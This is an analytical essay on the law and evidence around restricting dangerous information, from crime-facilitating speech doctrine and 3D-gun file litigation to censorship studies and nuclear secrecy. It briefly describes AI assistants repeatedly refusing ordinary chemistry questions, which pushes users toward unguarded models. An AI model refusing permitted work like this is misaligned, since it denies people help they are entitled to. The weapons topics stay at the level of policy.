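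This reasoning applies poorly to instruction. Volokh observes that a typical criminal needs the desire to commit the crime, the knowledge and ability to do it, and some reason not to be deterred by the risk of being caught. Advocacy influences the desire, usually slowly, and other people can argue against it, whereas instruction supplies the knowledge immediately and no counterargument can remove it. A bomb design is also at least as useful to a careful planner months before an attack as the day before.

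*Brandenburg* would therefore protect nearly all instruction, but the reason for that protection doesn't apply to instruction. Two federal appeals decisions have used the test anyway to protect advice on evading taxes and on running a street gang. Other decisions have denied protection to speech that intentionally helped tax evaders, drug makers or a contract killer. The Supreme Court has never settled the matter. In 2002 Justice John Paul Stevens suggested that *Brandenburg* perhaps shouldn't cover some speech that "performs a teaching function", but he was writing only for himself.

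### The *Hit Man* case

In 1993, James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired him. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual on contract killing published by Paladin Press, and had followed much of its advice. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit whatever the facts were. To get one, it agreed to assume, for that ruling, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire. A trial judge accepted Paladin's argument, but in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) a federal appeals court reversed the decision and let the case go to trial. It held that the First Amendment doesn't protect a publisher who intentionally helps people commit murder, even through a book.

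The stipulation makes it hard to say how far the ruling extends, since most publishers would never admit to that intention. But the judges also said that a jury could have inferred Paladin's intention without it, partly from how the company had marketed the book. They thought *Hit Man* had virtually no use except to criminals. Volokh rejects this, because most people probably read it out of curiosity or for a vicarious thrill. He agrees that the book was dangerous, but thinks judges who restrict such a book should admit that they are also keeping it from lawful readers.

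Paladin settled in 1999, before a jury could decide the case. It paid the families millions of dollars and stopped selling *Hit Man*. Other people then posted the book on the internet, and Volokh found several free copies with two quick searches. Damages were unlikely to deter someone like a student with a website, who had far less to lose than Paladin. Volokh suggests that the lawsuit may have made the book easier to get, since Paladin no longer had much reason to enforce its copyright.

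### The federal law on teaching bomb-making

In 1996, a year after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress asked the Justice Department to study how easily people could get instructions for making bombs and whether the government could restrict those instructions. The department's April 1997 report listed many bombings connected with particular publications. The department argued that the government could generally punish people for publishing such instructions if they intended to help others commit crimes, but not otherwise.

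Congress followed this distinction in a 1999 law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which created two offences. The first is teaching people to make or use explosives, or distributing information on how to do so, with the intent that somebody use the information in a federal crime of violence. The second is giving the information to a particular person, knowing that he or she intends to use it that way. A chemistry teacher with an ordinary class commits neither offence. In 2002 Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website, pleaded guilty to the first.

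An older federal statute is broader in one respect. It punishes teaching people to use or make firearms or explosives if the teacher has "reason to know" that the students will use them unlawfully in a civil disorder. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the convictions of black militants who had taught people to make explosives for "the coming revolution".

Requiring intent makes the newer law easier to defend, but it means that the same page can be legal on one website and criminal on another. After the authorities suppress a manual, opponents of censorship often post copies in protest. They don't intend to help bombers, so the law doesn't apply to them, but a bomber can use their copies just as well. To remove these copies, Congress would have to punish anyone who publishes the information knowing that some readers will misuse it. Volokh thinks such a rule might cover many textbooks and newspapers.

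Intent is also hard to prove because jurors usually have to infer it from circumstances, and they may be quicker to attribute bad intent to an anarchist than to a university press. Volokh therefore looks for a rule that doesn't depend on the publisher's intent.

### The exceptions Volokh would allow

Volokh would protect crime-facilitating speech in general and allow three exceptions.

The first exception covers speech to one person or a small group when the speaker knows that these listeners are likely to use it for a crime. Volokh is most confident about this exception because such speech probably has no lawful value to the listeners. The law treats sellers of ordinary tools similarly. A shop may sell metal-cutting equipment to the public, but the seller may be guilty of a crime if he knows that a particular customer wants it to break into a bank.

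The second exception is for facts that have almost no lawful use even when published widely, such as other people's passwords or social security numbers. Volokh supports this one more tentatively because he worries that judges will draw the line badly, or later use the exception to justify banning speech that has value.

The third exception is for speech that could help cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear attack or a plague, by which he means on the order of tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. It is the only exception that would let the government suppress widely published speech that has real lawful value. He illustrates the difficulty with a 2001 paper on a mousepox virus that could overcome a vaccine. The paper advanced science and warned governments that someone might do the same with smallpox, but it also made the threat worse.

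Volokh admits that a ban on such speech could backfire by hindering people who design defences more than it hinders attackers. He argues for allowing one partly because he predicts that judges will do so anyway. In 1979 a federal judge imposed a prior restraint, an order forbidding speech before publication, on a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. If judges permit such orders, Volokh wants them to openly base their decisions on the size of the possible harm. Otherwise they might say that instructions are "conduct" rather than speech, or that scientific speech deserves less protection than political speech, and those reasons would apply equally to a book on picking locks.

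The third exception is less precise than it looks. An ordinary cost-benefit test would multiply the size of a harm by its probability, but Volokh leaves out the probability because he thinks judges can't estimate it usefully. His test would seem to treat a paper with a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a plague like one with a one-in-a-hundred chance, unless judges also ask how much each paper would help an attacker. He says elsewhere that restrictions should distinguish substantial help from trivial help. Under that distinction, a remark that anthrax is deadly would stay protected, but in a wide range of less obvious cases judges would have to rely on experts, many of whom work for the government.

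Volokh's test would probably protect *Hit Man*, since Paladin sold it to the general public, most of its readers were harmless, and contract killing doesn't cause tens of thousands of deaths. The test would allow prosecutions for the second offence in the bomb-making law, which concerns a particular listener, but not most prosecutions for the first. His theory is about human speakers and listeners, so it doesn't settle whether the output of an AI assistant counts as speech.

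### Whether computer code is speech

Unlike a bomb manual, a computer program can do something without anyone reading it, and this difference has divided judges since the disputes over exporting encryption. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026), writing for a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed three earlier decisions that people often cite for the slogan "code is speech".

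The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program but first needed an export licence. In 1999 an appeals court ruled in his favour. The majority relied on the difference between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the translated version that a computer runs. It found that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. The dissenting judge thought that encryption source code was a "building tool", even if academics also used it to show one another what they had built. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

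Peter Junger, the law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to put encryption code on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court went further than Bernstein's judges and held that the First Amendment protects all source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Judges would consider what the code could do only when deciding whether the government had a good enough reason to regulate it.

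*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that programmers could communicate with each other through code, including object code. But they upheld the law that banned distributing the program, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc rather than any idea the code expressed. They applied "intermediate scrutiny", under which the government must show that a rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

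*Corley* shows the difference between coverage and protection. Speech is covered if the First Amendment requires the government to justify restricting it, and protected if that justification fails. The code in *Corley* was covered but not protected. Robbing a bank isn't covered, even though onlookers could learn from it how to rob one. Krause borrows this example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to argue that an act doesn't become speech merely because people could learn from it.

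### New Jersey's law on printable gun files

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for 3D printing guns and gun parts, including a single-shot plastic pistol. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing them for the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to distribute "digital instructions" that someone may use to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, if the recipient is in New Jersey and isn't a registered or licensed manufacturer. A separate clause bans unlicensed people from printing the guns. Someone who holds the free speech position could accept the ban on printing, which controls how people use the files, and still oppose the ban on distributing them.

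The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose members wanted the files, sued. They argued that all computer code is protected speech. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit rejected that argument. Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code but doesn't cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Whoever claims its protection has to show that the particular use of the code communicates something. To decide, judges should look at the facts of each case, including:

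- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how the writer or user interacts with it in practice;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause thought *Junger*'s comparison of code to music failed because playing a score is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. If all code were protected speech, she suggested, people who write ransomware could object to laws against distributing it.

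Her other comparison, to aeronautical charts, is the best argument that functional instructions are closer to tools than to ideas. Courts have treated a faulty chart as a defective product, like a broken compass, even though it consists entirely of information. The law professor Robert Post explains that users are meant to rely on a chart rather than think about its content. One could say the same of a file that somebody feeds into a printer without understanding it, and perhaps of written instructions so complete that the reader only has to follow them.

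But the case Krause cites on charts was about a book. Two people had become severely ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and in 1991 an appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. It contrasted charts with the book, which it called "pure thought and expression". So the tool argument works best for information that takes little human thought to use, and is weaker for text that a person has to read, understand and put into practice, like most instruction in chemistry or biology. Volokh drew a similar line in 2005. He left open how judges should treat source code, but said his analysis would still apply to a description of the same algorithm in ordinary language.

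The Third Circuit did not decide whether Defense Distributed's files are speech. It upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit because the complaint contained too little information. The plaintiffs had listed many kinds of file without explaining which of them the law banned, how people used them or what they expressed. The New Jersey statute doesn't cover some of the files listed, such as plain text files about federal gun laws. The complaint said that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but the judges considered this a bare assertion. The trial judge had told the plaintiffs what was missing and offered them a chance to add it, but they declined.

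Both sides have described the ruling in ways that suit them. The New York Law Journal's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), which the gun control group Everytown republished, presents the ruling as a defeat for the idea that the Constitution entitles anyone to download a gun file without a background check. The headline overstates the ruling, since a better complaint might still show that the First Amendment covers some of the files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames the dismissal largely on "legal technicalities". That explains more fairly why this lawsuit failed, but it plays down the new test that future plaintiffs in the Third Circuit will have to meet.

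### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and on August 10 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it. In the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the decision conflicts with *Junger*. They accept that judges may consider what code does, but only after deciding that the First Amendment covers it. They point out that the Supreme Court handles incitement and threats this way. Although both can cause serious harm, judges treat them as speech and then ask what the Constitution allows the government to punish.

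The order of the questions determines who has to prove what. New Jersey must justify its law if the First Amendment covers the files, but if coverage is in doubt, the publisher must first explain to a judge what the files communicate, and the state may never have to justify the law. Blackman and Flores warn that for unfamiliar technology, this explanation could require expert-level detail before either side has gathered evidence. They report that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within about two weeks and denied temporary relief to another plaintiff whose complaint lacked the necessary facts.

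The burden may be lighter than they suggest. Defense Distributed knows what its files contain and who uses them, and it could probably have described a few of them in some detail. But a small publisher facing a criminal law may not want to test how much detail is enough.

The petition also raises an unrelated question, whether the case should have gone back to a court in Texas, so the justices could take the case without addressing code. New Jersey initially chose not to respond. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), No. 26-184, shows that the Court asked the state on September 24 to respond by October 26. The Court later extended the deadline, and New Jersey filed its opposition brief on November 25. As of December 2, the docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case. The request suggests that at least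 one justice was interested, but the Court turns down many petitions after requesting a response.

### The British offence of possessing information

British law can punish people for reading dangerous information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such information online and has carried a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison.

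The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the reader meant to help terrorists. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of a mentally ill prisoner who said he had collected such material to annoy the prison staff. The judges held that this wasn't a "reasonable excuse", the statute's main defence. But they limited the offence to information that by its nature gives practical help to a terrorist, which excludes an ordinary street map. Journalists and academic researchers can rely on the defence, and once a defendant produces some evidence of a reasonable excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

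Britain also recognises a right to free expression, but the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" to protect national security or prevent crime. A reader who is merely curious about bombs would be safe under Volokh's rules, but in Britain could have to persuade a jury that curiosity was a good enough excuse. Free speech defenders object to this because it requires people to justify to the state what they read.

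The British approach, however, has a practical advantage for a government that wants fewer people to act on dangerous knowledge. American law mostly targets the people who distribute a manual, and it becomes much less effective when copies appear on foreign websites. The British police can still arrest someone in London for downloading a copy, even if they can't reach the publisher.

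## The position that partial friction still matters

Defenders of friction can accept that copies get out and that a determined person will find one. But most people who might do harm with dangerous knowledge are neither skilled nor persistent, so a small hurdle will stop many of them. Cyclists rely on the same reasoning when they buy a lock that any well-equipped thief could cut. Delaying the rest can also be useful, because it gives the police longer to notice a plot and doctors or engineers longer to prepare a defence.

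### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people in one year have a passing wish to do serious harm. If they can get instructions by asking one question, 200 of them try to use them. If a hurdle makes the instructions take several days to find, only 50 try. These 50 are more capable than average, so a larger share of them succeed.

| | Without the hurdle | With the hurdle |
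|---|---|---|
| People who try | 200 | 50 |
| Share who succeed | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful events | 20 | 10 |

The hurdle prevents three-quarters of the attempts but only half of the events. The 150 people who gave up would have caused ten events between them, a success rate of less than 7%. If 40% of the 50 who persisted had succeeded, they would have caused all 20 events themselves, and the hurdle would have prevented 150 attempts without preventing any harm. The benefit of a control therefore depends on how dangerous the people it deters would have been, as well as on how many it deters.

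The same hurdle would barely affect a funded state programme. Suppose each person or group needs two weeks of one person's work to get past it. That is enough to stop somebody with a passing wish. But a programme that employs 100 people for five years has about 26,000 weeks of work available, so it loses one part in 13,000. A government can also hire specialists or send spies, and its employees will keep working after their first enthusiasm has worn off.

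Halving the number of events is also less reassuring when a single one would be catastrophic. Halving the number of stabbings spares half the victims, but halving the number of epidemics still leaves ten, and the chance that all 50 people fail is about 1 in 70,000. The people who get past the hurdle are also the most likely to manage something difficult, so it may prevent a smaller share of the worst events than of ordinary ones.

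Friction helps more if catastrophes are already unlikely. Suppose friction cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of at least one in ten years falls from 18% to just under 10%, but over a century it falls only from 87% to 63%. Friction helps most if somebody uses the early years to develop a vaccine or a better way of detecting attacks.

### Secrets that nobody counts

Defenders of friction also argue that the historical record is biased against them, because a secret that holds usually goes unrecorded. If 30 out of 100 secrets leak and historians know about only those 30, every secret they can study will have leaked. Historians can study GCHQ's early work on public-key cryptography only because GCHQ eventually disclosed it. Cases where friction reduced use are also missing, since somebody who looks for a bomb manual and loses interest does not appear in court records.

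But hidden cases can also count against controls. If a spy copies a file and nobody notices, its owners will believe the file is still secret. Other secrets last because nobody wants them. So the selection effect is a reason to distrust a list of famous leaks, but it isn't evidence that controls work.

Better evidence would come from studying the people who gave up, but hardly anyone has been able to do this for weapons. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from research on internet censorship and suicide prevention.

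### Why few people climbed the Great Firewall

The Chinese government blocks many foreign websites with the Great Firewall. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends internet traffic through a computer abroad, can get around it. The firewall has not failed, though, which suggests that a control can work even when there is a way around it.

Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, told American officials that China's blocking of websites was largely effective. Surveys found that only 3–5% of urban residents in China used a VPN. China also blocked Twitter. The number of Twitter users who regularly gave their location as China was about the same as the number in Hong Kong, where the site was not blocked, even though China had around 100 times as many people online.

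Roberts, a political scientist, describes the firewall as a tax on information, because getting around it takes time and money. When researchers asked internet users who knew about VPNs why they didn't use one, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble. Very few said they were afraid. Those who did get around the firewall tended to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics. They resemble the 50 people in the worked example, who were more capable than those who gave up.

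Much of the censorship also goes unnoticed. In a survey of urban residents, only half of the internet users knew the firewall existed, and Roberts thinks many people mistake a blocked page for a technical fault. People also had Chinese websites to use instead. It is therefore hard to tell from these surveys how much of the effect came from the difficulty of reaching blocked sites and how much from a lack of interest in them.

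Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, separated the two by removing the hurdle. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside 331 who already used tools to get around the firewall. They gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of the remaining 1,476 free access to one of the best such tools for 18 months. It normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

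Only 53% of the students who were given just free access to the anti-censorship tool activated it, despite six rounds of reminders. By comparison, 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Even among the students who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news websites.

This result is some evidence against the friction position. If inconvenience had been the main thing keeping students from foreign news, many would have started reading it when the inconvenience disappeared. Most didn't, apparently because they hadn't much wanted to read it.

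But the students' interest could be raised. Chen and Yang sent newsletters about foreign news sites to another group with free access, which had little effect. They then sent the group four quizzes, paying $2.50 for each correct answer, with the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. During the quizzes, these students spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site. After the payments stopped, those who had activated the tool still spent 4.4 minutes a week more there than students who had received only access. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep the tool.

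Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news because they had never read it. Censorship therefore seems to reduce demand for such news as well as its supply. The quizzes worked somewhat like Bostrom's attention hazards, because they got students to look at material they could already have read. For weapons, this suggests publicity for a dangerous method could matter more than how easy the instructions are to download.

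One leak may be enough for a person who is searching, but the experiment also suggests that it doesn't inform everybody else. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The information did spread, but slowly. Chen and Yang estimated that the censorship could survive even if many more students got free access, as long as nobody encouraged them to use it.

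All these studies measured reading, mostly by people who meant no harm and had plenty of other things to read. Somebody who wants to poison a neighbour has a much stronger motive to keep looking than a student who has never opened a foreign newspaper. *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) argues that getting around censorship takes awareness that it exists, an incentive to seek the information, and the resources to reach it. A would-be attacker already has the incentive, and a refusal from an AI assistant supplies the awareness because, unlike the quiet removal of a social media post, it is visible to the user. The Chinese evidence therefore applies best to people who are curious or have a passing impulse, and poorly to committed attackers.

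### The Instagram block

Friction can also push people to learn how to evade it. On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. Roberts and William Hobbs studied how its users responded.

Roberts and Hobbs collected posts tagged with a location in mainland China. In their sample, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. By this measure the block worked on nearly half the users, but the other 53% had to find a way around the firewall. A program called VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in a single day, and they believe that people downloaded millions of VPNs.

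People who got a VPN to keep using Instagram could also open other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts from China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Most of the new users seemed to care more about celebrities than politics, but within a day or so they were mentioning Hong Kong's politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Hobbs and Roberts called this a gateway effect. It differs from what happened with *Spycatcher*, because the ban didn't make Instagram itself more popular.

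Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden, when people have no good substitute, and when they are unlikely to be punished for evading it. They didn't conclude that censorship generally backfires. The Chinese government later made VPNs harder to use, although it's unclear whether it did so because of the Instagram users.

A narrow control on weapons instructions should cause much less of this, because few people look for such instructions every day, but a broad one could cause more. If an AI assistant keeps refusing a student's ordinary chemistry questions, she may switch to an open-weight model without safeguards, and that model will also answer questions she would never have thought of asking. The Instagram data suggest that a control works better if it doesn't disrupt most people's habits, though they can't show how often AI users would switch models in this way.

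### Smaller packets of painkillers

Research on suicide prevention measures deaths rather than what people read. In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited packets of paracetamol, a painkiller also called acetaminophen, to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. The law did not stop buyers from going to a second shop.

Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, compared deaths in England and Wales after the pack sizes were reduced with a projection of the earlier trend. They estimated that paracetamol deaths that coroners recorded as suicide or of undetermined intent fell by 43%, or about 765 fewer deaths over 11¼ years. Registrations for paracetamol-related liver transplants fell by 61%, though the number of transplants didn't clearly change.

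Such a small obstacle could save lives because many overdoses are impulsive. According to *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, most people interviewed in earlier research after reaching hospital had considered the overdose only briefly, and they had often taken tablets already in the home. A smaller packet leaves fewer tablets at home during a crisis that may soon pass.

Other researchers have disputed whether the law caused the fall. In *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) found that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had fallen similarly. The aspirin comparison is weak because the law restricted aspirin too. But it didn't cover antidepressants, which were available only on prescription, so fatal poisonings may have been declining anyway. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) pointed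 out in a commentary, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, that paracetamol deaths had averaged 212 a year before the law and 154 afterwards. They sympathised with readers who found Morgan and colleagues' conclusion puzzling.

Hawton and colleagues had five more years of data than Morgan and colleagues, and their estimate hardly changed when they allowed for trends in other poisonings and in suicide generally. But *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that researchers did not see the benefits in Scotland, which had the same limits. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews, reports that five out of six studies found that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31%, while the evidence on deaths was mixed. The law probably saved lives, but the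 figure of 765 is much less certain than it sounds.

These studies also indicate that some people who give up on one method choose another, but often not enough to cancel the benefit. *UK legislation on analgesic packs* found that overdoses of ibuprofen, another painkiller, increased after the law, with little or no effect on deaths. Steeg and colleagues report that after measures that made household gas less poisonous, suicides by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and stayed about the same in three. But in the better studies of bans on highly hazardous pesticides, suicides by all methods combined fell by 7% to 45%.

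The painkiller law supports an important claim in the friction argument, that a hurdle almost anyone could get past may still prevent deaths. It is weaker evidence about controls on knowledge, because it restricted a product and kept no facts secret, much like limits on the ingredients of illegal drugs. An attack with an unusual weapon also takes longer to prepare than an overdose, so an attacker who gives up one evening can try again the next day. The comparison is closest for crude attacks that someone might carry out on impulse.

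The effect of restricting weapons knowledge would also be hard to detect statistically. Hawton and colleagues could detect a change because paracetamol killed well over a hundred people a year. If a control on weapons knowledge reduced attacks from four in a decade to two, nobody could tell whether the reduction was due to the control or to chance.

### Skills that documents don't convey

Some weapons are hard to make even when nobody restricts the instructions. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that people who study the spread of these weapons have paid too little attention to "intangible factors", such as how a programme organises its staff and how they share knowledge. A team can have the right papers and equipment and still fail, because much of the necessary skill is tacit.

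The Soviet Union had one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, with state money, trained scientists and decades to work. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* examined a former production site in Kazakhstan and concluded that developing a militarily useful weapon was "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Development also depended on skills that the staff had built up over years. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments therefore had reason to worry about where its weapons scientists would go, as well as what had happened to their documents.

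The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known case of a private group, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anybody. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, the same intangible factors that constrained large state programmes also constrained Aum and the small South African programme. Despite its difficulty with biological weapons, Aum killed more than a dozen people and injured many more in 1995, when its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

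Ouagrham-Gormley adds that secrecy makes these problems worse for weapon builders. A covert group can't easily advertise for specialists or ask an outside expert why an experiment failed. So a law against making biological weapons creates friction even if every scientific paper stays public, because it forces the work into hiding, where skills are harder to pass on.

The need for tacit knowledge doesn't stop people who already have it. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. If so, he didn't need a manual or a teacher, and controls on publication would not have stopped him.

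### Whether natural friction makes controls unnecessary

Opponents of information controls can use this evidence too. If the Soviet state needed years of practice as well as written methods, then hiding a paper from a lone amateur will hardly change what he can do. Aum's biological work failed for reasons other than restricted access to the literature. On this view, natural friction already provides most of the protection, and information controls mainly burden students and researchers.

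The remaining benefit depends on how many people would otherwise succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 people a year try to make a weapon, and the work is so difficult that only one in 500 succeeds. On average, that is one success every ten years, so a control that halves the number of attempts would prevent one every 20 years. This is a small benefit from a rule that affects every biology department if the weapon might kill three people, but the rule could still be worthwhile if the weapon might kill a hundred thousand.

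The benefit is smaller still if the same people fail at both hurdles. Suppose 1,000 people need to find the instructions and do the laboratory work, and each hurdle would stop 90% of them. If the two abilities are unrelated, only about ten people get past both. If the 100 who can do the laboratory work are also the 100 who can find the instructions, all 100 succeed and the control adds nothing. Real cases lie somewhere in between, but a trained microbiologist is usually good at finding papers too. This is a serious objection to controls on specialist knowledge, and a better one than the claim that friction never works.

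Defenders of controls can answer that natural friction doesn't always last, as with PCR. Each time a machine takes over a skill, written instructions become more useful to an amateur, and researchers have begun to test whether an AI assistant can also do some of a teacher's work. By the time a skill becomes easy, it may be too late to withhold the papers that depend on it, which is a reason to control some information before it looks dangerous. But nobody can say which laboratory skills will become easy next, so a cautious official could use the same argument to withhold a great deal of ordinary biology.

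## Nuclear weapons: whether secrecy or materials slowed the spread

Both sides of the argument about information controls cite nuclear weapons. More than 80 years after the first test, only nine countries have them, and the United States has kept weapon designs secret by law for nearly all of that time. Defenders of secrecy count this as a success. Sceptics point out that the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb before the Americans had tested it, and that physicists without any secret documents later designed one of their own.

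A design isn't enough to make a bomb. A country also needs fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), which takes large industrial plants to produce. It needs engineers who can turn drawings into a working device, and a government that wants the weapon enough to pay for it and face the reaction abroad. Any of these requirements could have kept the number of nuclear states low.

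### The physicists who stopped publishing

Scientists acting on their own were the first to keep nuclear secrets. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and physicists elsewhere soon saw that this might make a bomb possible. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré at Columbia University, began urging colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to keep their results from Nazi Germany.

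Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the plan the scientists discussed. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, and the journals would delay publishing them. The plan failed in 1939, partly because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in France. American officials didn't want to run such a scheme. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. That June, the physicist Gregory Breit began running a committee that reviewed papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones only to selected researchers.

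The most important paper they withheld indicated that graphite would work very well in the kind of reactor they had in mind, which needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned from graphite to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

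Few other cases support secrecy as well as this one. The physicists gave up little by staying silent, they kept silent through the years when it mattered, and German scientists made a mistake that a single published number could have corrected. The silence may not have prevented a German bomb, however. Dennis writes that in about October 1941 Germany decided against a project on the American scale, so in the supposed race "only one party was actually running". A working reactor might have changed that decision.

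Secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed that the work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported the research by then.

### What Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, told each worker only what the job required. Quist reports that this rule significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost caused a nuclear accident at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But it did help keep the project secret from most of the government. Secrecy also served the several wartime purposes that Wellerstein lists in a reply to reviewers of his book, printed in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), *Roundtable Review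 15-11*, such as surprising Japan and hiding the project from Congress, which officials feared would shut it down.

Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the government published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Soviet designers read the Smyth Report, which came out in Russian in 1946. But the report contained much more about the uranium bomb than about the plutonium bomb, and according to Dennis the chemistry and machining of plutonium were among the project's real secrets. Wellerstein thinks the attention given to basic physics and high-level decisions helped protect the technical work by obscuring what the chemists, metallurgists and engineers had done.

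Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, told the Soviets much more. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by the University of Edinburgh scholars MacKenzie and Spinardi, Fuchs gave them a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it included some of the best physicists in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

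One reason is that Soviet scientists couldn't get identical parts. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted by Rindzevičiūtė, noted that even the solder, washers and epoxies were different in the Soviet Union, so its scientists had to establish the properties of their own materials. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the Soviets used Fuchs's data as a goal and as a way to coordinate their research and check their results. He said this is "not the use that most people assume".

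It is hard to say how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union, because a country can work on a design while it produces the material for the bomb. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country needs four years to make enough plutonium and three to work out a design. If it does both at once, it will have a bomb in four years. If a spy cuts the design work to one year, the bomb still takes four, because the designers have to wait for the plutonium. But if the country can get its plutonium ready-made, the same spy saves it two years. Keeping a design secret delays a bomb only if the design would be finished after the material. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country that the war had devastated, so Fuchs's help with the design may have done little to speed up its bomb.

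Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. It too tried to copy the plutonium bomb, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a noticeably different design. Experienced people, like documents, were evidently not enough, since the British also had to make their own plutonium.

### Restricted Data

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was among those who, after the war, wanted to control nuclear materials more than documents. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have restricted technical information but left basic science free. Legislators had trouble separating the two. Then, early in 1946, Groves leaked the news that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) suggests that without this leak the category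 of Restricted Data might never have existed. The final Act put nearly all information about atomic energy into that category.

Because Restricted Data is "born secret", the government can only remove facts from the category, not add them. Quist notes that someone without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it.

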